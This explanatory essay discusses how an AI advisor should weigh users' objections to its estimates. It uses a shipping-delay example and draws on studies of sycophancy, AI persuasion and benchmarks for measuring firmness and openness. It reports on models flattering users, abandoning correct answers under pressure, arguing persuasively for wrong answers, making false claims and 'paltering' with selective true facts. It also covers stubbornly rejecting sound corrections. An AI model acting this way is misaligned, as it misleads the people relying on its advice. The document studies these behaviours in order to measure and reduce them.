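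| How the AI behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Gave examples that fitted the person's idea | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Gave examples that contradicted it | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who thought the rule was "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12 and become more confident without learning that the idea was too narrow. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's ideas. Random examples worked far better but made people much less confident. People may also have found random examples less pleasant to work with, since 16% of those who received them left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those whose ideas the AI confirmed.

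Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person can be misled if they think the AI has picked its examples without regard to their view. Suppose the manufacturer considers it equally likely that the carrier is late 70% or 30% of the time. An agreeable advisor describes three late deliveries. If the manufacturer takes them for a random sample, each multiplies the odds of the 70% rate by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, and the manufacturer becomes 93% sure of that rate. A representative sample of ten deliveries, with three late, would have left them only 3% sure of it.

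The advisor could do this while keeping its own estimate at 30% and saying only true things about the three deliveries. So when a user asks for examples, it should say how it chose them or give the totals.

The number puzzle is artificial and had low stakes. Also, talking to a chatbot does not always make people's decisions diverge more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a default chatbot reduced divergence by 0.134 standard deviations compared with a control group.

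### Language models have preferences of this kind too

An advisor may have to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, such as when the freight agent estimates 70% and the port's software gives 40%. In 2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight language models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). All eight rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

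The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each source, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one source. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. Most of the models now favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, about 70% of the bets went to it, though an ideal judge would have chosen it half the time.

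In January 2026, the researchers repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the models had become much better at betting on the more accurate source. Their bets still showed some sign of a bias towards algorithms, but it was no longer statistically clear. Developers have since released stronger models, so we can't tell from either set of results which way a current advisor leans.

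A developer can test whether labels affect an advisor's trust by giving it the same record, such as nine correct predictions out of ten, and attributing it first to "the port's software" and then to "the freight agent". If the advisor trusts the software more, the label is affecting its judgement. Asking the advisor how much it trusts experts is not enough, because the 2024 models' stated trust did not match their behaviour.

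### What a rejection says about the estimate

If the advisor's last forecast was visibly wrong, the manufacturer may reject the next one whether or not it is sound. They may also reject any figure they had no part in choosing. In either case, the rejection is about as likely if the 30% estimate is sound as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the advisor should keep the estimate.

A manufacturer who is angry about last month's delay may also have learned something from the port this morning, so the advisor can't assume that anger explains the rejection. It can ask, "Do you know something new about this shipment, or are you worried because of the last forecast?" It can also offer a separate planning figure. If the manufacturer then accepts leaving the advisor's 30% estimate unchanged, they probably wanted control over the plan and didn't disagree with the estimate.

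### Relying on the advisor too much

Users may also accept estimates they should question. Most of these experiments can't measure how often this happens, because the advice was usually good. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, the less confident participants accepted about 70% of the final recommendations, but every recommendation was sound. The study cites earlier work in which novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny, and in which incorrect AI advice misled inexperienced radiologists more easily than experienced ones.

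Averages can also hide people who rely on advice too much. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 45%, but the standard deviation was 37 points. Weights spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of only 29 points, so many participants must have been near the extremes, either largely ignoring the advice or largely adopting it.

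If the user and the advisor have independent errors of the same typical size, adopting the advisor's number outright and ignoring it both leave a typical error 41% larger than averaging the two estimates would. The error can be even larger when the user has private information, such as news of the strike vote, and defers to an estimate that leaves it out.

The advisor should also be careful about treating agreement as confirmation. Suppose a deferential user objects to only 10% of estimates for shipments that turn out late and 4% for shipments that arrive on time. The user's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, which lowers a 30% estimate of lateness only to 29%, while an objection has a ratio of 2.5 and raises it to 52%. A bare "that seems low" from this user therefore deserves more attention than the same words from someone who objects to every estimate.

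As a precaution, the advisor can record its estimate, ask the manufacturer for their own figure and anything they have heard, and only then show them its estimate. Over a few dozen shipments, comparing the two initial estimates with the final figure for each will show how much weight the manufacturer gives the advice, and whether they give it more when it is right.

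## Defending the estimate and leaving the decision to the user

An advisor that keeps its estimate has to tell the user. A useful reply includes the number, the one or two most important reasons for it, what the objection changed, and what evidence would change the number. The advisor can take most of this from the record it wrote before reading the objection.

Suppose the manufacturer answers the 30% estimate with "That's wrong, it's nearer 70%". This manufacturer objects to nearly every estimate, so the figure should stay where it is. A good reply would be:

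> I still think there's a 30% chance that your container will arrive late. This carrier delivered 60 of its last 200 containers late. Its record on your route is worse, but your ship left on time, which roughly offsets that. I haven't changed my estimate because I don't know what your 70% is based on. I've found no news of a strike or storm at the port, and either would raise my estimate a lot. Have you heard something I haven't?

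A bad reply would be:

> That's a really important point, and you know your business far better than I do. Delays are very hard to predict, so it would be wise to assume the container may well be late. My estimate is still 30%, though.

The second reply praises a point the manufacturer never made and gives no reason for the 30%. Its wording suggests that a delay is likely, even though a 30% chance means one is unlikely. The manufacturer also can't tell what information would be worth sending.

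If the objection changes the estimate, the advisor should say by how much and why, as in "I've raised it from 30% to 39% because the shipments you worry about have been late more often than the others."

The advisor can also fail by arguing too hard. It could send 300 words with a dozen statistics about port congestion and the carrier's fleet, all supporting 30%. The manufacturer can't check them all before Friday and may give in. Experiments suggest that this would be the most persuasive of the three replies, whether or not 30% is right.

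### Evidence can change people's minds

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute the evidence they had given. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it.

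The conversations lasted about eight minutes. In two experiments, belief fell 16.8 and 12.3 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others. In the first, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the others. The effect had not faded two months later.

These figures may need small corrections. *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the paper didn't match those in the analysis code, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper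 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Newer studies extend the finding to other beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations in which an AI fact-checked their claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a similar effect, and *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes one for emerging theories. Several of the same researchers worked on these studies, so Nyhan's replications are especially useful.

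An advisor with good evidence therefore has reason to present it, even to a user who seems certain. Presenting the evidence would probably achieve more than repeating "it's 30%."

### The same ability works for wrong answers

In the conspiracy studies, the AI almost always argued for the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them.

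The last column of this table, calculated from the results, gives the likelihood ratio for a quiz taker's choice of an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer | Value of agreement as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 2.1 |
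| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.8 |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and harmed them more when it argued for a falsehood. As a result, a person's agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right than the same person's unaided choice. If the manufacturer accepts 30% after a long argument, the advisor shouldn't treat that as confirmation of its estimate.

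In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people who took the quiz alone were right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy was 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

Quiz takers became more sceptical with experience. They went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had remained at least 80% sure of the right one. There was no such drop for human persuaders. An advisor that argues hard for a bad estimate may therefore find it harder to persuade the user when it is right.

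Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a similar test with conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model argued either for the theory or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for the theory |
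|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Telling the model to be accurate greatly reduced its ability to mislead people but had little effect on its ability to correct them, partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory, or started promoting it but ended up arguing against it. In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 persuaded people both for and against the theory, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against it even when told to argue for it.

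The damage was also reversible. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

But even the model that had to be accurate raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do this by "paltering", misleading someone with true statements, for example by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An advisor could palter in defence of 30% by mentioning that the ship left on time but not that the carrier does worse on this route. The good reply therefore mentions the carrier's record on this route, although it counts against the estimate.

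### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers varied the models' training and instructions, then checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

Among eight persuasion strategies, filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the information available about the person added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

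The extra claims were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o followed the strategy of giving information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

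*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared their arguments in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

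Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The persuasive effect did mostly fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that is too slow to help in a shipping dispute that ends on Friday.

Political opinions differ from numerical estimates, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that results vary widely with the context. Still, a manufacturer given a dozen unfamiliar statistics is probably no better at spotting the false ones. A friendly tone may make this worse. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was badly wrong.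 Tools for verifying its claims made them more sceptical, which is a good reason to link to the delivery log and the carrier's tracking page.

### Better forecasts from a flawed assistant

A persuasive assistant with poor judgement can still improve its users' accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, while another's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

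Both assistants made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group's. One question produced extreme results, and without it the gains were about 40% with the careful assistant and just under 30% with the overconfident one.

The overconfident assistant presumably still supplied useful facts and rough figures, which people could use without adopting its confidence. The result therefore supports giving users information, but not sounding more certain than the evidence warrants. The experiment also compared whole groups, so it doesn't show what happened when the assistant argued against a user's sound estimate.

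### Hearing both sides

If one persuasive voice can mislead people, a second one arguing the other side might help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as safety concerns about "mirror life". Some people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Others questioned a single copy that defended either the true statement or the false one.

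After the debate, the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The advocate argued for each statement equally often, so gains and losses would tend to cancel out.

The advantage of debate is less certain than it looks from these figures. The debate group started with more wrong answers to correct, and judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

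When language models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An advisor therefore shouldn't assume that its estimate will improve if it stages a debate and judges it alone. It can give the user the best case for each figure. For example, it can explain that the carrier's record supports 30%, while four late deliveries out of six on this route support a higher figure.

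### How hard the advisor should argue

There is a good case for arguing vigorously. A user with a mistaken estimate may lose a lot of money or stay at home with appendicitis. People usually give advice too little weight, and a timid reply gives them even less reason to use it. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that an honest advisor can correct people nearly as well as one that is free to lie.

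The case for restraint is that a mistaken advisor usually doesn't know it is mistaken, so it will argue for an inaccurate estimate of 30% as sincerely as for an accurate one. The user may then stop mentioning facts that would reveal the error.

Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the balance. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Arguing would therefore improve users' accuracy on average only if the advisor were right in more than 55% of cases:

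15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1) = 0.55.

With DeepSeek's results, the figure is 68%. These percentages depend on the quiz questions and on the assumptions that every mistake is equally serious and that an honest mistake is as persuasive as a deliberate lie.

The record to compare with these figures is again the advisor's record in disagreements with similar users, not its overall accuracy.

The advisor should state its number clearly and argue for it briefly. It should give a few reasons the user can check, include the strongest fact against its estimate, and ask the user what it has missed. If the user objects again without new information, it can restate the number in a sentence and move on. When a mistake could be serious, it should make the warning plainer and easier to verify without making it longer. For the patient with suspected appendicitis, "You need someone to examine you today" is better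 than a long explanation of abdominal pain.

### When the disagreement affects the decision

Often the advisor doesn't need to win the argument at all, because both estimates support the same decision, as they did with the £1,000 standby parts. Suppose the manufacturer can instead pay £20,000 for air freight, which would prevent a stoppage costing £100,000 if the container is late. Air freight is worth buying, on average, when the chance of lateness is above

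£20,000 ÷ £100,000 = 20%.

| Chance of lateness | Average cost of waiting | Cost of air freight | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £20,000 | Wait |
| 30% | £30,000 | £20,000 | Air freight |
| 70% | £70,000 | £20,000 | Air freight |

The advisor's 30% and the manufacturer's 70% both support air freight. If the manufacturer says 10% instead, the two estimates support different choices, even though 10% is closer to 30% than 70% is. The advisor should therefore check which side of the threshold each estimate falls on, not only how far apart they are.

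The threshold depends on facts that the manufacturer usually knows better than the advisor. If air freight prevents only four stoppages in five, the threshold rises to 25%. If a stoppage would also lose the manufacturer a customer worth £400,000, the threshold falls to 4%, and air freight is justified even at the manufacturer's own estimate of 10%. Asking "What would a late delivery cost you?" may be more useful than arguing further about the port.

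An advisor can forecast better than the user without being the better judge of what to do. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point to a forecasting competition that highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions. They also note that a badly calibrated probability, a late warning and a losing trade have different consequences, which the size of the forecasting error alone can't capture.

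The manufacturer may also have good reasons not to choose the option with the lowest average cost. A firm with £15,000 in the bank can't afford air freight however high the probability is, and a firm that a single stoppage would bankrupt might buy it even at 5%. The advisor can point out a cost the manufacturer seems to have forgotten, but should leave the choice to the manufacturer, who has to live with the result.

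### Planning with the user's number

Suppose the manufacturer hears all this, still believes 10%, and asks the advisor to plan on that basis. The advisor can do so without endorsing the figure:

> With your figure of 10%, waiting costs £10,000 on average, so the plan is to wait. I estimate 30%, which would make waiting cost £30,000 on average. Air freight becomes cheaper above 20%. You can still book it until noon on Thursday, so I've scheduled a check of the ship's position for Thursday morning.

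The plan follows the manufacturer's request and specifies when it would stop making sense. The Thursday check costs almost nothing and could produce evidence that both sides accept.

The advisor should label the 10% as the manufacturer's assumption wherever it appears, but needs to give its own estimate only once, near any result that depends on the difference. In a budget for 12 similar shipments without air freight, the manufacturer's figure implies 1.2 stoppages costing £120,000, and the advisor's implies 3.6 costing £360,000. A bank that sees only the first total would reasonably think the advisor had forecast it. If the manufacturer asks the advisor to present 10% as its own forecast, the advisor should decline and offer to label it "management's assumption" instead.

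An advisor should also limit its deference when someone else bears the risk. A parent can decide how much uncertainty to accept about a parcel, but if the advisor thinks the parent's child has appendicitis, it should keep urging the parent to take the child to a doctor.

### When to get a second opinion

High stakes alone don't make a second opinion worthwhile. If the user would buy air freight whether the estimate was 30% or 70%, a second opinion that only settles which estimate is right won't help with that decision.

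A second opinion could be worth a good deal if the estimates are 30% and 10%. If the two figures seem equally likely to be right, their average is 20%, and waiting and air freight each cost £20,000 on average. If a second opinion could show which figure was right, the manufacturer would wait in half of cases, at an average cost of £10,000, and buy air freight in the other half, for £20,000. This would reduce the average cost to £15,000, so the opinion would be worth up to £5,000. If the advisor's figure has an 80% chance of being right, the same calculation gives £2,000. A real second opinion seldom settles a question completely, so it would be worth less.

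A port agent who can see the berth and hasn't heard either estimate is a better choice for a second opinion than another language model reading the same log. In medicine, the most useful second opinion usually comes from someone who can examine the patient. If the advisor thinks appendicitis is 80% likely and the patient thinks it is only 20% likely, the advisor can recommend an examination without first persuading the patient of the 80%, because few people would knowingly stay at home with a one in five chance of appendicitis.

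A second opinion is also worth getting when the choice is hard to reverse and nobody has checked the main reason behind the estimate. If there is no time for one, the advisor can suggest the option that is easiest to undo, such as reserving space on a flight with free cancellation.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how their models should handle disagreement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey exactly as much confidence as it has and not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Anthropic also wants it to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, partly because a model that talks to so many people could shift the views of a whole society. Claude can voice concerns about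 a user's plan but should respect choices that are the user's to make.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models not to change their position just to agree with the user, to express uncertainty when it matters, and not to steer users towards an agenda. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should point it out and then respect the user's decision.

The two documents would lead to much the same answer about the shipment. The advisor should keep its 30% estimate, say so openly, and help the manufacturer plan with 10% if they choose to. The documents differ more in form, as Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement, while OpenAI makes more use of specific rules and sample replies.

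Neither document gives a formula for how much an objection should change a probability. So a model trying to follow either one could still raise its estimate from 30% to 50% when a user says "nearer 70%" without giving a reason, mistaking the user's confidence for evidence.

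## Scoring firmness and openness together

A developer could look for that mistake by measuring how often the advisor changes its answer after an objection, which researchers call the flip rate. But an advisor that never changes its answer gets the best possible score, a flip rate of zero.

Many flips are improvements. *FIGS* (2026) applied another benchmark's flip count to conversations in which the user had good grounds for a correction, and 14 of the 25 flips were correct updates.

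A low flip rate can also come from stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source such as a textbook, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus rejected many correct answers.

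### Two rates and their average

A fair score needs two rates. The false reversal rate is the share of right answers that the advisor abandons after a mistaken objection. The successful correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a valid objection. Calculating either rate requires knowing whether the first answer was right. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which tests models as engineering tutors, points out that including problems a model could not solve in the first place overstates the sycophancy of weaker models.

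Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. An advisor that never changes its answer scores 0.5, because it keeps every right answer and fixes no wrong ones. One that always gives way also scores 0.5.

Here are three imaginary advisors, first with balanced accuracy and then with the results of 100 objections, of which 80 are mistaken and 20 sound:

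| Advisor | False reversals | Sound objections accepted | Balanced accuracy | Flips in 100 objections | Errors in 100 objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 96% | 0.78 | 51.2 | 32 + 0.8 = 32.8 |
| B | 0% | 10% | 0.55 | 2 | 0 + 18 = 18 |
| C | 12% | 92% | 0.90 | 28 | 9.6 + 1.6 = 11.2 |

The flip rate ranks B first, although B rejects nine out of ten sound objections. Balanced accuracy ranks C first and B last. The total number of errors also ranks C first, but it puts B ahead of A, because most of these objections are mistaken and A gives in to many of them.

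The order therefore depends on how often users' objections are sound. B makes fewer errors than A if less than about 32% of objections are sound, and fewer than C if less than about 13% are. A makes fewer errors than C only if more than 87.5% are sound.

To measure this share, a developer needs a random sample of real objections, each checked against the facts. A benchmark can't provide it, because someone has usually chosen the mix of objections. The share also changes when the advisor becomes more accurate. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, 25% of objections are sound. If its accuracy rises to 95% and users behave as before, the share falls to 14%. B is then almost as good as C, although neither has become better at judging objections.

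### Putting a price on each error

Counting errors treats them as equally serious. If s is the share of objections that are sound, the expected cost of an objection is

Firmness and openness can be scored together as the expected loss per disagreement: (1 − s) × false reversal rate × loss from a false reversal + s × missed correction rate × loss from a missed correction. Here s is the share of disagreements in which the advisor should change its estimate. The false reversal rate is how often the advisor changes an estimate it should have kept, as a fraction of the cases where it should keep it. The missed correction rate is how often it keeps an estimate it should have changed, as a fraction of the cases where it should change it. A lower score is better.

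The missed correction rate is one minus the successful correction rate. The manufacturer can pay £20,000 for air freight to prevent a stoppage costing £100,000. If every objection says the container will be late, a false reversal wastes the £20,000, and a missed correction costs £80,000, the stoppage minus the air freight that would have prevented it. Over the same 100 objections, A's errors cost £704,000, B's £1,440,000 and C's £320,000, so A again does better than B despite making nearly twice as many errors.

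Balanced accuracy gave the same order because two differences cancel out. Mistaken objections are four times as common as sound ones, but a missed correction does four times as much harm as a false reversal. In general, balanced accuracy ranks advisors correctly only when the harm from each error offsets the mix of objections in this way. It is a reasonable summary when nobody knows the mix or the harm, but a developer who knows both should use them.

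### SycoBench-600

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures both rates with 600 four-option multiple-choice questions from eight subject areas. If the model's first answer is right, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority or suggests a particular wrong option in separate follow-ups. If it is wrong, the user suggests the right option. Each message comes in three wordings. Sinha tested seven assistants and concluded that a model's willingness to change its answer does not show that it can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

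Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, reanalysed the logs for 555 of the questions, leaving out 45 that had had ambiguous or duplicate options. They report the gap between the two rates, which converts directly into balanced accuracy:

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed after a correct suggestion | Balanced accuracy | Right answers that survived all three pressures |
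|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 0.86 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 0.81 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 0.77 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 0.76 | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.9% | 43.4% | 0.67 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 0.64 | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 75.6% | 0.57 | 28% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles advisor A, and GPT-4o-mini resembles B. But GPT-4o-mini was firm only when the user suggested a specific wrong answer. It changed most of its right answers when the user expressed doubt or appealed to authority, so testing with one kind of objection can't establish that a model is firm.

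Nee and colleagues also tested three small open models. SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so it scored 0.5. Gemma3-4B abandoned 49.9% of its right answers and fixed only 35.8% of its wrong ones. Its score of 0.43 is worse than it would have earned by never changing an answer.

All ten models are old, and the scores of the more accurate ones are imprecise because they made so few mistakes to correct. Testing stronger models would therefore require harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with a wrong answer in only 78 of 1,665 conversations, and its balanced accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.86.

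The suggestions also came without evidence. A user who proposes option C sounds the same whether C is right or wrong, so a model can do well only by recognising the right answer when someone points to it. That skill is useful, but it differs from weighing new evidence, such as news of a strike vote.

Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what matters about a numerical estimate. A model that switches from option B to option C has either made a mistake or corrected one, but an advisor that moves from 30% to 45% may have moved in the right direction and gone half as far as it should have, or twice as far. If the advisor says 30%, the user says 70%, and the best estimate is 40%, the user is wrong about the number but right about the direction. Multiple-choice answers also don't show whether the advisor's original estimate was calibrated before the user objected.

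### Scoring a revised number

The developer should score probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

Some natural alternatives are not proper. If the developer scores the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an advisor that believes 30% has an expected error of 0.42 if it reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 0%. Counting how often revisions move towards the outcome can also favour the wrong revision. Suppose a bare objection justifies raising the chance of a late container from 30% to 39%. The container still has a 61% chance of arriving on time, so an advisor that wrongly lowered its estimate would move towards the outcome more often than one that correctly raised it.

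The developer can use the Brier score to compare the estimate's squared error before and after the objection. Moving from 30% to 45% lowers the error from 0.49 to 0.30 if the container is late, and raises it from 0.09 to 0.20 if it is on time. The move lowers the expected error only if the true chance of lateness is above 37.5%, the midpoint of the two estimates. Squared error also works for quantities. If the hall takes 110 litres of paint, an advisor that moves from 100 to 104 litres cuts its squared error from 100 to 36.

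The average change can still hide bad judgement. This table gives the expected Brier scores of three ways of responding, when half of the objections come from someone who objects to everything and half report a strike vote:

| Objection | Justified estimate | Keep 30% | Always compromise at 45% | Move to the justified estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a habitual objector | 30% | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.210 |
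| Strike vote | 63% | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.233 |
| Average | | 0.276 | 0.249 | 0.222 |

An advisor that always compromises at 45% scores better on average than one that holds firm, even though it ignores what the user said. The developer should therefore report the change in score separately for sound and mistaken objections, as with the two rates.

Small gains take a lot of data to detect. Raising an estimate from 30% to 63% after a strike vote improves the score by 0.109 on average, and it would take about 35 such shipments for that gain to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. The user whose bare objections have a ratio of 1.5 provides much less information. Moving to 39% when that user objects and to 22% when they stay silent improves the score by only 0.007, which would take about 470 shipments to detect.

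A forecasting agent can become more confident without its forecasts getting better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* compares agents trained in different ways as they research ForecastBench questions. One agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160. Another agent's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

### Comparing the movement with a justified one

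If the developer knows roughly how strong an objection is as evidence, they can score the size of the advisor's movement without waiting for the outcome. Log-odds is the natural scale because a given likelihood ratio always produces the same movement, whatever the starting estimate. A strike vote with a likelihood ratio of 4 justifies a movement of 1.39. Going from 30% to 45% is a movement of 0.65, or 47% of the justified amount. After a bare objection with a ratio of 1.5, the same 15-point change is 1.6 times the justified amount. If an objection has no value as evidence, the justified movement is zero, so the developer can't calculate a ratio and should report the movement itself.

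Even when nobody knows how strong the evidence was, we can check whether an advisor's changes of mind look rational over many questions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). It proves that a rational forecaster's average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. An estimate that goes from 30% to 50% and back twice has a movement of 0.16 but no reduction in uncertainty. That can happen once for good reasons, but an advisor that does it in many conversations is reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting world events and found about 20% too much movement.

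If an advisor updates rationally, its current estimate should not predict whether its next change will be up or down. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests this in language models by regressing the changes in their estimates on their starting estimates. The slope was usually positive, meaning that high estimates tended to rise and low ones to fall as the models reasoned. Models with steeper slopes also tended to have worse Brier scores.

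A serious weakness of both tests is that an advisor can pass them without ever changing its estimate. Such an advisor would have a slope of exactly zero, and it would also pass Augenblick and Rabin's test if its estimates were calibrated. The BASIL measure also needs no outcomes, but it checks a model's revisions against the model's own stated probabilities, which may be poor. Real outcomes are still needed to find out whether an advisor is missing good evidence.

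### Judging by the outcome or by the evidence

After the dockworkers vote to strike, the advisor raises its probability that the container will be late from 30% to 63%. On Wednesday night the union calls the strike off, and the container arrives on time. The revision has increased the advisor's squared error from 0.09 to 0.40. Scoring by this one outcome would count the revision as a false reversal, even though it was right given what anyone knew on Tuesday.

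The evidence available at the time is the better standard for judging a single revision, as Shapira and colleagues argue, but whoever judges that evidence may be wrong about how much a strike vote should change the estimate. A developer can use evidence and outcomes to check each other. Reviewers who have not seen the outcomes first decide how large a change each objection justified. The developer then looks at whether containers were late about 63% of the time when the reviewers said 63%. If only 40% were late, the reviewers overrated strike votes, and an advisor that moved less than they recommended deserves credit.

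It is very important that neither the reviewers nor whoever writes the objections know the outcomes. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models increasingly detailed briefings on 40 questions from a prediction site. A language model wrote two sets of briefings, one with access to the answers and one without. The average probability the models gave the actual outcome rose from 52% to 69% with the first set, but only from 52% to 57% with the second. An audit found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases in the first set, so the writer had apparently selected and strengthened evidence for the correct answer. Jenkins and Cardei allow that the second writer may simply have had weaker evidence to offer. Either way, if a developer's "sound objections" come from someone who knows the answer, the advisor may seem much more open to evidence than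 it will be with real users.

### Building the test

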